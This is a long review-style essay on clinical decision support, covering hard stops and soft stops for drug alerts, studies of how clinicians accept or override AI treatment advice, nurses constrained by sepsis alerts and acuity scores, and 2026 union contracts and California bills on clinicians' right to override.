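A 2018 systematic review by Powers and colleagues at Yale covered 32 articles on hard stops. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that most of the studies found improvements, including fewer allergic reactions to drugs, fewer unnecessary MRI scans for back pain and fewer preventable blood clots in trauma patients. But only four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops. Hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, on orders to renew physical restraints, both kinds of alert improved ordering and neither did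 better than the other. None of the 32 compared how often the two kinds of alert led to adverse events, so the review found no direct evidence on the question that ended the Philadelphia trial, whether a block harms more patients than a dismissible warning does.

Ten studies in the review described how clinicians reacted to hard stops, and in three of these they disliked the stops enough to find ways around them. At one site, doctors who had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before finishing a note stopped using that note template. At another, the researchers suspected staff of typing in false values to stay below the threshold that would trigger a block. At the third, doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this left contradictory statements in the record. An evaded hard stop wastes time, as an ignored soft stop does, but it can also put false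 information in the patient's record, which other clinicians then rely on.

Clinicians accepted hard stops more readily where the designers had involved them, responded quickly to complaints and revised the alerts several times. At one site, the researchers thought the hard stops were acceptable mainly because they were rare. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organization, similarly recommends in *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) that hospitals involve doctors and pharmacists in the decision before introducing a block.

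### Better prescribing, and the missing evidence on patients

Recent reviews suggest that the gap in the Philadelphia results is typical of research on drug warnings. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, of which 58 (84.1%) found that alerts improved prescribing. The proportion was lower in randomized trials (8 of 13) than in weaker designs (50 of 56). For interaction alerts, the type that Strom's team tested, only five of ten results were favorable. Only 11 studies reported on patients' health, and seven of those found a benefit. The Philadelphia trial is among the studies that found better prescribing and also among those that found no benefit for patients.

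Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, applied a stricter standard of evidence and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They searched for studies of interaction alerts published between 1990 and 2024 that had a control group and measured clinical, workflow or workload effects, and found eight, with 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing, though the result was only just statistically significant. They did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit and a modest harm, so the review leaves open whether alerts prevent these interactions. Deaths were slightly more common with alerts (0.14% against 0.07%), but they were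 so rare that chance could explain the difference.

Hospitals can also try to make warnings more effective by showing fewer of them. *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a notice from the American Organization for Nursing Leadership, summarizes a randomized trial in nine intensive care units. The software warned doctors only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care, and patients received 12% fewer of those combinations. This is a much smaller change than the halving in Philadelphia, but it measures the drugs patients received, whereas the Philadelphia figure measures what prescribers did in the ten minutes after a warning.

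### Learning from the overrides

A hospital that lets clinicians override a warning gets a record of their disagreement. If the record shows that doctors keep rejecting a warning for the same good reason, the hospital can fix the warning.

To do this, somebody has to sort the reasons, and every system has its own list. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, a report for AHRQ, drew on 30 articles and on 150 reasons that health systems and software companies supplied. They grouped them into six families:

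- the advice does not apply to this patient
- it arrived at the wrong moment or in the wrong setting
- the clinician disputes the evidence
- the clinician worries about the effect on the patient's health
- it conflicts with what the patient wants
- it is inconvenient or impossible to carry out

A hospital can sort its own list into these families to see how an alert needs to be fixed. If most overrides fall into the first family, for example, the rule probably lacks some information about the patient. If most fall into the second, the rule may be fine but the alert may appear at the wrong time.

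Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, go further and propose training clinical AI on overrides. They model this on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers improve a language model by having people choose between its answers. A doctor who rejects the software's recommendation and does something else has also chosen between two options, and here the hospital can later see how the patient fared.

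Clinicians override advice for reasons that have nothing to do with its quality. Singh and colleagues distinguish five kinds of override: the clinician may have information that the software lacks, disagree on the same facts, lack the time, have to follow a local protocol, or lack the skill or confidence to carry out the advice. In their example, 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians turn down a heart-failure drug that guidelines recommend because they have never started a patient on it. A naive system will treat those refusals as evidence against the drug and stop suggesting it, which they call "suppression bias".

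Their solution is to give more weight to clinicians who are competent in the relevant area. In the model, the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative *a′* to the recommendation *r* is

P(*a′* preferred to *r*) = σ(β × [value of *a′* − value of *r*])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β grows with the clinician's skill. Suppose that the alternative really is better by one unit. (The numbers are invented.) With a β of 3, an expert will prefer it 95% of the time, so an expert's override is strong evidence that the recommendation was wrong. With a β of 0.5, a novice will prefer it only 62% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin, and the system should learn little from the novice's choice.

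This is a sensible way to think about overrides, but so far it is only a framework. Singh and colleagues work for Altitude, the company that developed it while running a service of this kind, and they are still testing its predictions. The software has to infer why a clinician disagreed, and if it attributes too many rejections to lack of skill, it will discount clinicians who are pointing out its mistakes. The value of each action in the model also depends on how insurers pay for care, so a system trained this way could learn to recommend actions because they pay better under the contract.

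The Boston study gives another reason for caution, because the reasons clinicians enter for overriding alerts are often unreliable or missing. Prescribers who promised to monitor the patient mostly did not, and 80 of the 98 who chose "other" left the explanation blank. Checking what happened to the patient afterwards, as Slight and colleagues did, takes longer than counting menu choices but is much more informative.

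A hard stop makes this kind of learning more difficult. When the software blocks an order and the doctor gives up, the log records compliance, whether the doctor agreed with the alert or just had no time to phone. Finding the four delays in Philadelphia required monthly reviews of patients' care.

### When a block is defensible

A hard stop is most justified when the blocked order is almost never right and the patient can safely wait while exceptions are resolved. A dose mistyped as a hundred times too large meets both conditions, since the doctor would want it corrected. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole met neither, because some patients need both drugs, and for some of them a delay of a few days is dangerous.

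The Harvard practices treated the same pair of drugs differently. Their software had three levels of interaction warning. It used hard stops only for life-threatening interactions, where the prescriber had to discontinue one of the drugs to proceed. Warfarin with this antibiotic was one level down, where the prescriber could continue after giving a reason. The pair accounted for 14 of the 496 overrides that Slight and colleagues sampled. They rejected only one override in the whole sample because of bleeding, so they must have accepted nearly all of these 14. Doctors can often manage the risk by testing more frequently how fast the patient's blood clots, but the same study found that this testing is far from certain to happen. Other designs fall between these two levels. Penda Health in Nairobi, for example, makes clinicians read the warning but doesn't block the order.

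A hospital that blocks an order should design the override as carefully as the warning. The override should work whichever of the two drugs the prescriber is adding, and the alert should clearly explain how to use it. Someone with the authority to release the order has to be available at night, when junior doctors do much of the prescribing. A patient who already takes one of the drugs should not accidentally be taken off it while staff discuss whether to allow the other.

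The hospital also needs to notice when a doctor does not phone the pharmacy about a blocked order. The Philadelphia alert relied on a busy resident to make that call, and if the resident forgot, the patient went without the drug. A safer version would notify a pharmacist of every blocked order and have the pharmacist phone the prescriber if nobody had resolved it within, say, an hour. This would combine the trial's two arms by keeping the block but having the pharmacist make the call, as happened before the trial. Strom's team did not test this combination. It would take up pharmacists' time, which is another reason to block very few orders.

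## Studies of AI treatment advice: why clinicians insist on the final decision

The Philadelphia alert applied one fixed rule to two drugs, and doctors already knew the combination was dangerous. Treatment advice from machine learning usually has weaker evidence behind it. A model may recommend a dose where experienced doctors disagree, and often nobody can tell afterwards whether a different dose would have worked better. When researchers show clinicians such advice, most want to keep the final decision. An override button addresses only some of their reasons.

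### Taking part of the advice

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors treat the infection and also give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They often have to judge how much of each to give, and when. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues studied how 24 intensive-care clinicians at a large US hospital system used AI advice on these two treatments.

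The advice came from the AI Clinician, a well-known model that the team rebuilt from the records of 18,143 sepsis patients. For each four-hour period, the model assigns a patient to one of 750 groups with similar vital signs and test results. It then compares 25 treatments for that group (five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor) and recommends the one that appears best for survival based on past records. Nobody had yet tested on current patients whether following the advice saved lives.

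Each clinician worked through four real cases on a screen while thinking aloud. The first came without AI advice. The second came with a recommendation in plain text, the third added a chart of the measurements behind it, and the fourth replaced that chart with one comparing five possible treatments. The team picked moments when the model disagreed with what doctors had most often done.

The clinicians chose whether to increase each treatment, reduce it or leave it alone. Their choices matched the AI's on both treatments 33% of the time when they could not see its advice and about 42% of the time when they could. A difference this small could easily be chance in a study of 24 people, and the case without advice always came first, so practice may have played a part. The clinicians' comments while they worked were more informative:

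| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision as if the advice were not there |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took up some parts and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed it completely or not at all, depending on the case |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

One negotiator had no real objection to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. Another agreed with the general plan and was glad to let the AI choose the amount of fluid, because that left one fewer decision to make. The negotiators rated the usefulness of the advice at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 2.8 for the others.

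Software that offers only "accept" and "override" would log 58% of the assisted decisions as overrides, including those where the clinician followed the advice on fluids and rejected only the drug. A recommendation that could not be overridden would rule out the most common way these clinicians used the advice.

It is not clear whether negotiating was good for patients. The model often gave several treatments similar scores, so changing part of a recommendation may have lowered the score only slightly. But the advice may also have led to some odd compromises. Without it, 63% of decisions matched what most of the senior doctors chose, compared with 50% with it. Of the 36 assisted decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only six fully matched the AI's. The drop was not statistically significant, but the results suggest that advice can move clinicians away from usual practice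 without getting them to follow the model's recommendation.

### Two minutes to decide

Software can also organize a patient's information and highlight abnormal values without recommending anything, which would avoid most arguments about who decides. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with giving recommendations in an online experiment with 35 clinicians from six US health systems, all trained in emergency care for injuries.

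Each clinician listened to 12 simulated emergencies based on real injured children. They had about two minutes per case to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, a neurosurgical procedure or other urgent treatment. Three cases came without AI and three with a display that organized the information. The other six had the same display plus recommendations on transfusion and neurosurgery, which appeared at the end. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. Each clinician was due to receive 12 recommendations, nine right and three wrong.

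Clinicians made the right decision about 55% of the time without AI and about two thirds of the time with information and recommendations (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone may not have helped at all (odds ratio 1.26, 0.79 to 1.98). The direct comparison between information alone and information with recommendations was not statistically significant either, so these results don't show that adding recommendations is better than giving information alone.

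The recommendations also cannot explain the whole improvement. Clinicians often settled on an answer before the recommendation appeared, and those answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 55 or 56% for equally early answers in the other two conditions. Chance or easier cases may explain part of the gap.

The most useful figures concern clinicians who had already answered when a recommendation contradicted them:

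| Situation | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept their own |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong, advice right | 15 | 51 |
| Clinician right, advice wrong | 2 | 29 |

Because these clinicians were free to refuse advice, they avoided almost all of the harm from wrong advice but also missed most of the benefit of right advice. The 51 refusals in the first row were mistaken overrides. As with the critiquing version of ONCOCIN, the clinicians had formed an opinion before they saw the machine's advice, which seems to make them less likely to copy it blindly but also less likely to accept useful corrections.

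### How many clinicians ask for the last word

Clinicians insist most clearly on a final human decision in interviews. For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), Cooper, Haroon and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians (family doctors, nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians) in the English West Midlands about a planned AI tool for patients with several long-term illnesses. The researchers asked participants to imagine using the tool to choose an antidepressant for a patient who had other illnesses and took several medicines. Sixteen of the 20 said that an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any decision the tool advised on.

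A Dutch team asked similar questions about ARGUS, an algorithm that uses routine health records to rule out coronary artery disease and spare patients a scan. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) report in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* that five of 11 cardiologists and nine of 20 patients wanted a professional to always check the result and be able to overrule it. The article appeared in October 2026, but the interviews took place between September 2020 and May 2021, before most doctors had used a chatbot.

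These counts show how many people raised a point in a fairly free conversation. The other six cardiologists did not say they would accept binding advice, so "five of 11" probably underestimates how many wanted an override.

Another study published in October 2026 comes from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, most of them from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. In the survey, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient, but only 44% said so for a critically ill one. In the interviews, a nurse practitioner said that anyone using a supportive tool "should be able to override the tool's recommendation". Ten of the 11 preferred a mock alert that let them opt in to a change over one that required them to opt out. The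 two alerts also differed in wording, so control may not have been the only reason for the preference.

A small part of the same study suggests the opposite about severity. When five doctors and advanced practice providers discussed a patient in septic shock, they saw little use for AI in routine first steps but were more open to it for harder choices, such as which vasopressor to use. Five people are too few to overturn a survey of 57, but the two findings could both hold if clinicians distrust AI with very sick patients in general and still want its help when they are unsure.

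### Facts about the patient that the software lacks

Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the sepsis study said they would want to examine the patient further before deciding. They mentioned raising the patient's legs, which shows whether more fluid is likely to help, and bedside ultrasound. The AI had neither result. One doctor said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, the next step would be to walk into the room, do both tests and decide from the results.

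Intensive-care staff in Bristol use the term "end-of-bed" information for what they know about a patient that is difficult to capture in data. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports group interviews with seven nurses and resident doctors. One doctor gave the example of patients with delirium, who may need constant physical and verbal help to stay safe. A family doctor in the West Midlands made a similar point about depression, saying that you can hear on the phone that a patient sounds brighter.

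Algorithms may also lack information about what the patient wants. Four of the 11 Dutch cardiologists said that doctors should accommodate patients' needs, even if this meant an extra test to calm their fears. An algorithm may correctly calculate that a scan is unlikely to find anything and still be wrong to advise against one for a patient who needs the reassurance.

This is a good reason for an override, because the clinician may know something decisive that the model does not. But better data could partly address it. A hospital could enter the ultrasound result into the system and let the model recalculate, which might settle the disagreement without an override. It is much harder to enter a patient's fear or the look of someone about to get worse.

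Extra information about the patient also cannot explain most of the refusals in the sepsis study. The clinicians could not examine anybody, and Sivaraman and colleagues note that they had roughly the same information as the AI. Seven of them still ignored its recommendations in every case. They relied on their own reading of the same numbers, which may have been better than the model's.

### Responsibility without control

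Ten of the 11 Dutch cardiologists said the clinician should remain fully responsible for decisions made with ARGUS. Some were uneasy about this because they would have to answer for the mistakes of an algorithm whose workings they could not see.

One cardiologist linked responsibility to control. If rules always required one action for a score above 6 and another for a score below 6, the cardiologist argued, doctors would be "forced into a straitjacket" and would no longer be responsible. The cardiologist did not think such rules were desirable.

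It is unfair to blame people for decisions they could not change, but this argument only requires that whoever controls a decision also be responsible for it. A hospital could satisfy it by giving the doctor an override or by making the software company responsible for the result. A family doctor interviewed by Cooper and colleagues seemed open to the second solution, but would feel comfortable only if the company took liability for errors. In this doctor's view, if the doctor remained liable, the AI could flag possible problems but should not make the decision.

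For some clinicians, the demand for an override depends on who is legally liable when treatment goes wrong. But fairness to the doctor is separate from patient safety. Even if the manufacturer were fully liable and no court ever blamed a doctor, a binding system could still harm patients, and an override could protect them.

Clinicians can also keep control of a decision when they are required to use the software. One Dutch cardiologist wanted everybody in the hospital to use the algorithm, because colleagues who didn't use it would undermine it. Under such a rule, doctors would have to consult the advice but could still disagree with it.

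### Advice without an explanation

All 57 clinicians in the Emory survey rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights, and the median answer was neutral. In the West Midlands, nine of 20 professionals said they would have more confidence in a recommendation if it came with its rationale.

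*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (Bolton, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British experiment with 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals. Each clinician read 12 written cases of patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether they could switch to oral antibiotics. For some cases, the clinicians also saw recommendations from an AI system, with explanations available on separate pages. They opened the explanations only 9% of the time.

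In the sepsis study, explanations appeared on the screen automatically. On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated advice with a chart of the underlying measurements 0.83 points more useful than plain-text advice, and it increased their confidence more. But they agreed with the AI about as often as before. The explanations may also have made the work harder, since clinicians rated the case with the chart of alternatives about one point more difficult than the case without AI. Because the charts always appeared in the same order, some of these differences may reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

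Clinicians may sincerely want explanations despite the low figure. They may want one mainly when advice surprises them, and knowing that they could check may be reassuring in itself. Several clinicians in the sepsis study also wanted a different kind of explanation. They said that their trust would depend on published evidence that the tool improved outcomes, which a chart about an individual patient cannot provide. Yet when Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians before designing their display, 17 wanted it to include recommended treatments and only three wanted details of the model's performance. Doctors may prefer to read such evidence once, before adopting a tool, rather than while treating a bleeding child.

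Clinicians therefore want explanations mainly because they want better information. This is an indirect reason to let them override the AI, because an explanation can expose a mistake, and they then need to be able to act on it. In the sepsis study, one doctor went against the AI because they could not see why a low level of urea in the blood was a reason to give fluids instead of vasopressors.

### Disagreement on the record

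Some clinicians worry about the consequences of rejecting AI advice. The emergency physicians whom Mastrianni's team interviewed raised the legal consequences of disagreeing with AI, especially if the hospital stored the AI's recommendations in the patient's record. Participants in the later experiment also feared that colleagues might distrust them if they departed from the advice. A surgical resident expected that being junior would make them more afraid to contradict the AI, because they assumed its developers had trained it on the best standard of care.

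It is hard to say how common this fear is. In the West Midlands, only three of 20 professionals mentioned legal worries about not following a recommendation. Two others thought AI could protect them by documenting the reasons for a decision.

An override button doesn't remove this fear and may make it worse, because each use can leave a record that the doctor may have to defend. Hospitals could reduce the fear by setting a clear policy on responsibility, as Mastrianni and colleagues recommend, or by keeping override records out of staff appraisals. Deleting the records would be a poor solution because hospitals need them to find bad AI advice.

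None of these studies tested whether recording disagreement changes what clinicians decide. The trauma experiment was anonymous and had no real patients, so clinicians faced no consequences for rejecting the AI's advice. They may reject it less often on a real ward, where their team is watching and lawyers can read the record.

### Professional standing

Half of the West Midlands professionals described clinical work as a craft that depends on human intuition, and they were proud of handling patients who did not fit the guidelines. One family doctor never wanted to become "a servant of an AI". In the sepsis study, five clinicians judged the AI by whether it matched their own practice. One of them said a recommendation was not useful if it differed from what they would do.

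This is a weaker reason for an override than the others, because software cannot correct doctors who accept only advice they already agree with. Eleven of the 20 West Midlands professionals would trust the tool when it suggested a familiar course of action, while others would be wary, particularly of unfamiliar suggestions. Drogt and colleagues saw the same tendency among the cardiologists they studied, and warn that confirmation bias, favoring evidence for what one already believes, can be as dangerous as automation bias.

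Pride only partly explains this resistance. The intuition these clinicians described includes noticing how a patient looks and sounds, which is real information. Seniority does not fully explain the resistance either. Both clinicians who accepted at least some of the sepsis advice every time were senior physicians, and two of the seven who ignored it were not.

Some clinicians would even give up the final decision under the right conditions. One very experienced physician in the sepsis study, who was suspicious of other doctors' habits, suggested that developers could win doctors over by showing them that the system made the same choice as they did 95% of the time. It could then run overnight so that "you don't have to wake up". This physician cared about whose judgement the system followed, and seemed willing to accept a good enough copy of their own.

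### What clinicians say and what they do

Interviews do not reliably show how much AI affects decisions, because clinicians do not always notice its influence. In the antibiotic experiment, half of the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions. Most decisions were similar with and without it, and clinicians often ignored its incorrect advice. But where Bolton and colleagues found a statistical difference, the advice had made clinicians less likely to switch patients to oral antibiotics. The odds ratio was 0.13, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.50. The clearest change came in a case where a second, guideline-based program also advised against switching, so the AI may not have caused all of that change.

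CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), a summary from the research network that ran the experiment, presents the results as challenging fears that clinicians will rely too much on AI. That is too optimistic, because the experiment used only 12 written cases and the clinicians knew that researchers were studying their decisions. The summary also says that hospitals switch patients to oral antibiotics too rarely. The tool was meant to support earlier switching, but it had its clearest effect when it advised against switching, perhaps because cautious advice is easier to accept.

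Clinicians who insist on oversight may not check an AI tool's advice much. One West Midlands family doctor expected to trust the tool without double-checking it, because checking would defeat the purpose. Under a rule requiring human approval, this doctor would still formally make the final decision.

None of these studies tested advice that clinicians could not override, so the claim that clinicians would reject such a system rests on their stated views, some of which are conditional. Clinicians found ways around several older hard stops, which is some evidence of how they might behave, but those hard stops mostly enforced simple rules. Clinicians might resist binding advice from a machine-learning model more strongly because they understand it less, or they might get used to it.

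Clinicians' freedom to refuse the advice also makes it harder to test whether the advice is good. Clinicians want trial evidence before they follow a model, but a trial can show little benefit if the clinicians in it don't follow the model. Sivaraman and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and point out that clinicians' distrust will distort the measured effect unless a randomized trial requires them to use the AI. Their own results suggest that even requiring use would not be enough, because clinicians who accept the recommended fluids but postpone the vasopressor and change the dose are testing a treatment plan that the model did not recommend.

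## Nurses' alerts and insurers' predictions: advice made binding by the institution

The Philadelphia alert blocked orders in the software. Elsewhere, the software only advises, but a protocol, a performance target or a rule about whose permission is needed makes the advice nearly binding. Nurses and insurers' case managers are especially exposed to this because they usually lack authority that someone above them holds.

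### From a sepsis flag to a blood test

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was caring for a patient with leukemia when an alert flagged him for sepsis. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, she was sure the alert was wrong because she thought the algorithm had not taken the leukemia into account. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for any flagged patient. Beebe could override the alert only with a physician's approval, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs.

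A physician could cancel the required action, but the nurse at the bedside could not. Nurses also risked discipline for refusing a correct alarm but not for following a false one, because the rules required them to follow alarms.

The rule has a practical purpose, because nurses often need a doctor's order before they can do tests, and a standing protocol lets them start without waiting for one. University of Utah Health's *Process Map* (2015), for example, shows a warning score of five or more triggering a page, after which the nurse places a set of sepsis orders that includes blood cultures and repeated checks of vital signs. A protocol like this helps nurses act quickly, but it becomes a problem when they have no matching authority to stop.

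How much that matters depends on the required action. An unnecessary blood test is a small harm compared with missing sepsis, but some sepsis treatments are dangerous for the wrong patient. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes such a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada. A sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse, who runs the shift, told nurse Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not handle the fluid, which might flood her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

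The physician's decision supports Hart's judgement, though it was luck that a physician was close enough to hear. The hospital would not comment on the case, but told the magazine that AI "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams". The hospital may sincerely intend this, but in Hart's account the flag had already become an instruction from his superior by the time it reached him, and a different on-screen display could not have changed that.

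Other hospitals have sought the nurse's judgement earlier. In a system that the San Diego broadcaster KPBS (2018) described, the software prompted the nurse to assess whether the patient's symptoms suggested sepsis, and paged a doctor only if the nurse agreed. The nurse usually reported a false alarm. Fast breathing can come from a walk down the corridor, and a high white cell count means little in someone with cancer. After one alarm, the software did not notify nurses about the patient again for 12 hours, which reduced interruptions but meant that the patient could get worse without a new alert.

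This design still creates work for staff. At Banner Health, a sepsis algorithm monitored more than 312,000 patients between 2011 and 2013. Staff had to examine each flagged patient, override the false alerts and document them, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Algorithm Accidentally Predicted Which Hospital Patients Were Most Likely To Die*. Each alert might take only a few minutes. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one, which pulled them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to the care teams. Both accounts can be true, because Mitchell objected to mandatory review and Kaiser described who makes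 the final decision.

### Why hospitals want a fast response

Hospitals have good reason to push staff to respond to alerts, since untreated sepsis can kill within hours. UCSF School of Pharmacy (2015) reported that an alert in an emergency department sped up drug delivery, and cited a 2006 review of more than 2,000 patients with septic shock in which the timing of effective antibiotics was a critical factor. But faster antibiotics do not guarantee a better outcome, and patients who get them quickly may differ from those who do not.

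The best evidence on deaths comes from a randomized trial in Saudi Arabia. Arabi and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA*, introduced electronic sepsis screening in 45 hospital wards at randomly chosen times and followed about 60,000 patients. After statistical adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with screening. Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Medicine*, studied how quickly clinicians responded to a different alert in five US hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. This study was not randomized, so some of the difference may reflect which alerts were easy to confirm.

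These results strongly support requiring staff to look at an alert promptly, but they give much weaker support for requiring treatment regardless of what staff find, because the quick response in the US study began with a clinician evaluating the alert. A hospital could require a nurse to assess the patient within minutes and still let that nurse cancel the fluids.

The case for requiring staff to follow the software also depends on the software being accurate. Many US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a large medical records software company, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than advertised. Epic says that the model improved outcomes in clinical studies and that a second version performs better. If a hospital wrote a protocol for the first version, the protocol stays just as strict after the model's accuracy turns out to be poor, unless someone changes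 it.

### Scores that nurses cannot change

National Nurses United, the biggest US union of registered nurses, ran the largest survey on this. More than 2,300 members responded between January 18 and March 4, 2024. Many questions concerned software that scores patients. An acuity score, for instance, measures how ill or fragile a patient is, and hospitals use it to predict how many hours of nursing the patient will need.

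| Software | Nurses the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acuity scores | The half whose employers use them | 69% said the score did not match their own assessment |
| Automated reports at shift changes | Those whose employers use them | 48% said the report did not match their own assessment |
| Pain scores and wound assessments from images or sound | Those at facilities that use them | 29% could not change the result |
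| Scores for outcome, complications or readiness for discharge | Those at facilities that use them | 40% could not change the score |

The union was campaigning at the time for an immediate pause on AI in health care, and nurses with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. It also did not report how many nurses the 29% and the 40% were based on, so the figures can't be generalized to all American nurses. They are still evidence that such tools exist in a fair number of workplaces. A mismatch also doesn't prove that the nurse was right, since a union that wants more staff has an interest in higher acuity scores, and a hospital that pays for the staff has an interest in lower ones.

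Nurses who cannot edit a score don't always have to obey it. A nurse who cannot correct a patient's discharge score may still be able to tell the doctor that the patient isn't ready. The acuity score is harder to counteract because it is used in a staffing decision made elsewhere. If it is too low, the ward will have one nurse too few that night, even if the nurse on the ward disagrees with the score.

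UCLA Health tries to correct its acuity tool through a yearly survey of nurses. Its *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* reports that the health system has collected 15,000 surveys since 2021. Nurses rank their patients from most to least difficult that day, and the team compares these rankings with the tool's scores. This is probably better than letting every nurse raise scores at will, but the feedback doesn't improve staffing until the next year.

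Scheduling software raises the same problem. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a nurse who spends a week looking for someone on staff who can override the AI that assigned her a shift. The nurse is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so the story shows what nurses complain about but not how often it happens.

Targets can bind staff even when no rule requires them to follow advice. The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports complaints from call-center nurses that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), a Kaiser worker who answers patients' calls said her hoarse voice made her struggle with software that scored her empathy.

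### Contracts and the right to refuse

Nurses' unions have begun to bargain over these tools. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai in New York ratified contracts with AI protections in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, after a strike that began on January 12. The state nurses' association, NYSNA, says that more than 20,000 nurses at 12 private hospitals eventually won such safeguards for the first time. In October, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified their first agreement on AI. The agreement is meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement, according to Goldstein (2026) in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*.

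Montefiore's contract bars the hospital from requiring AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions, but the first disputes under it concern jobs. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) reports that 12 nurses who checked that treatments were coded so that insurers would pay lost their positions in July, when Montefiore moved the work to a contractor. In the first grievance, the nurses say the hospital issued layoff notices without holding a meeting that the contract requires if AI reduces staffing or undermines care. They filed the second because they suspect that managers are now doing union members' work. Montefiore calls the contractor's tool a "nonclinical program" for paperwork, and its executives reportedly do not know exactly which technology the contractor uses.

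Both grievances show that a right to refuse AI is difficult to enforce if the parties cannot agree on whether a tool is clinical, or even whether it is AI. The clause on overrides would have the same weakness, though neither grievance tests it.

A union contract can also give nurses a say before a tool arrives. At UC Davis, Beebe used her contract to request a formal discussion about BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked patients' vital signs and raised alerts. She got few clear answers about how quickly nurses had to respond. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe says nurses were already noticing the sickest patients faster than the device did.

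### Two California bills, one signed

California's legislature passed two bills on the subject in 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the weaker one on September 30. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), health facilities must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed clinicians can still exercise independent judgement when AI informs their care. The governor's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes this as letting doctors make the final call.

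An April version of the bill had gone further, requiring facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output and that a professional exercised independent judgement when approving a decision (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). The California Hospital Association objected that only the clinician can exercise judgement, so a hospital would be liable for something it could not do itself. This is a fair objection to the word "ensure", though hospitals control the workload, protocols and discipline that determine whether clinicians can exercise independent judgement. The association became neutral after legislators amended the bill.

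The other bill addressed Beebe's situation directly. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) prohibited employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding, or relying on, clinical AI within the worker's professional role. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any policy that required them to accept the software's output or not override it. The bill also barred developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override bad advice freed them from liability.

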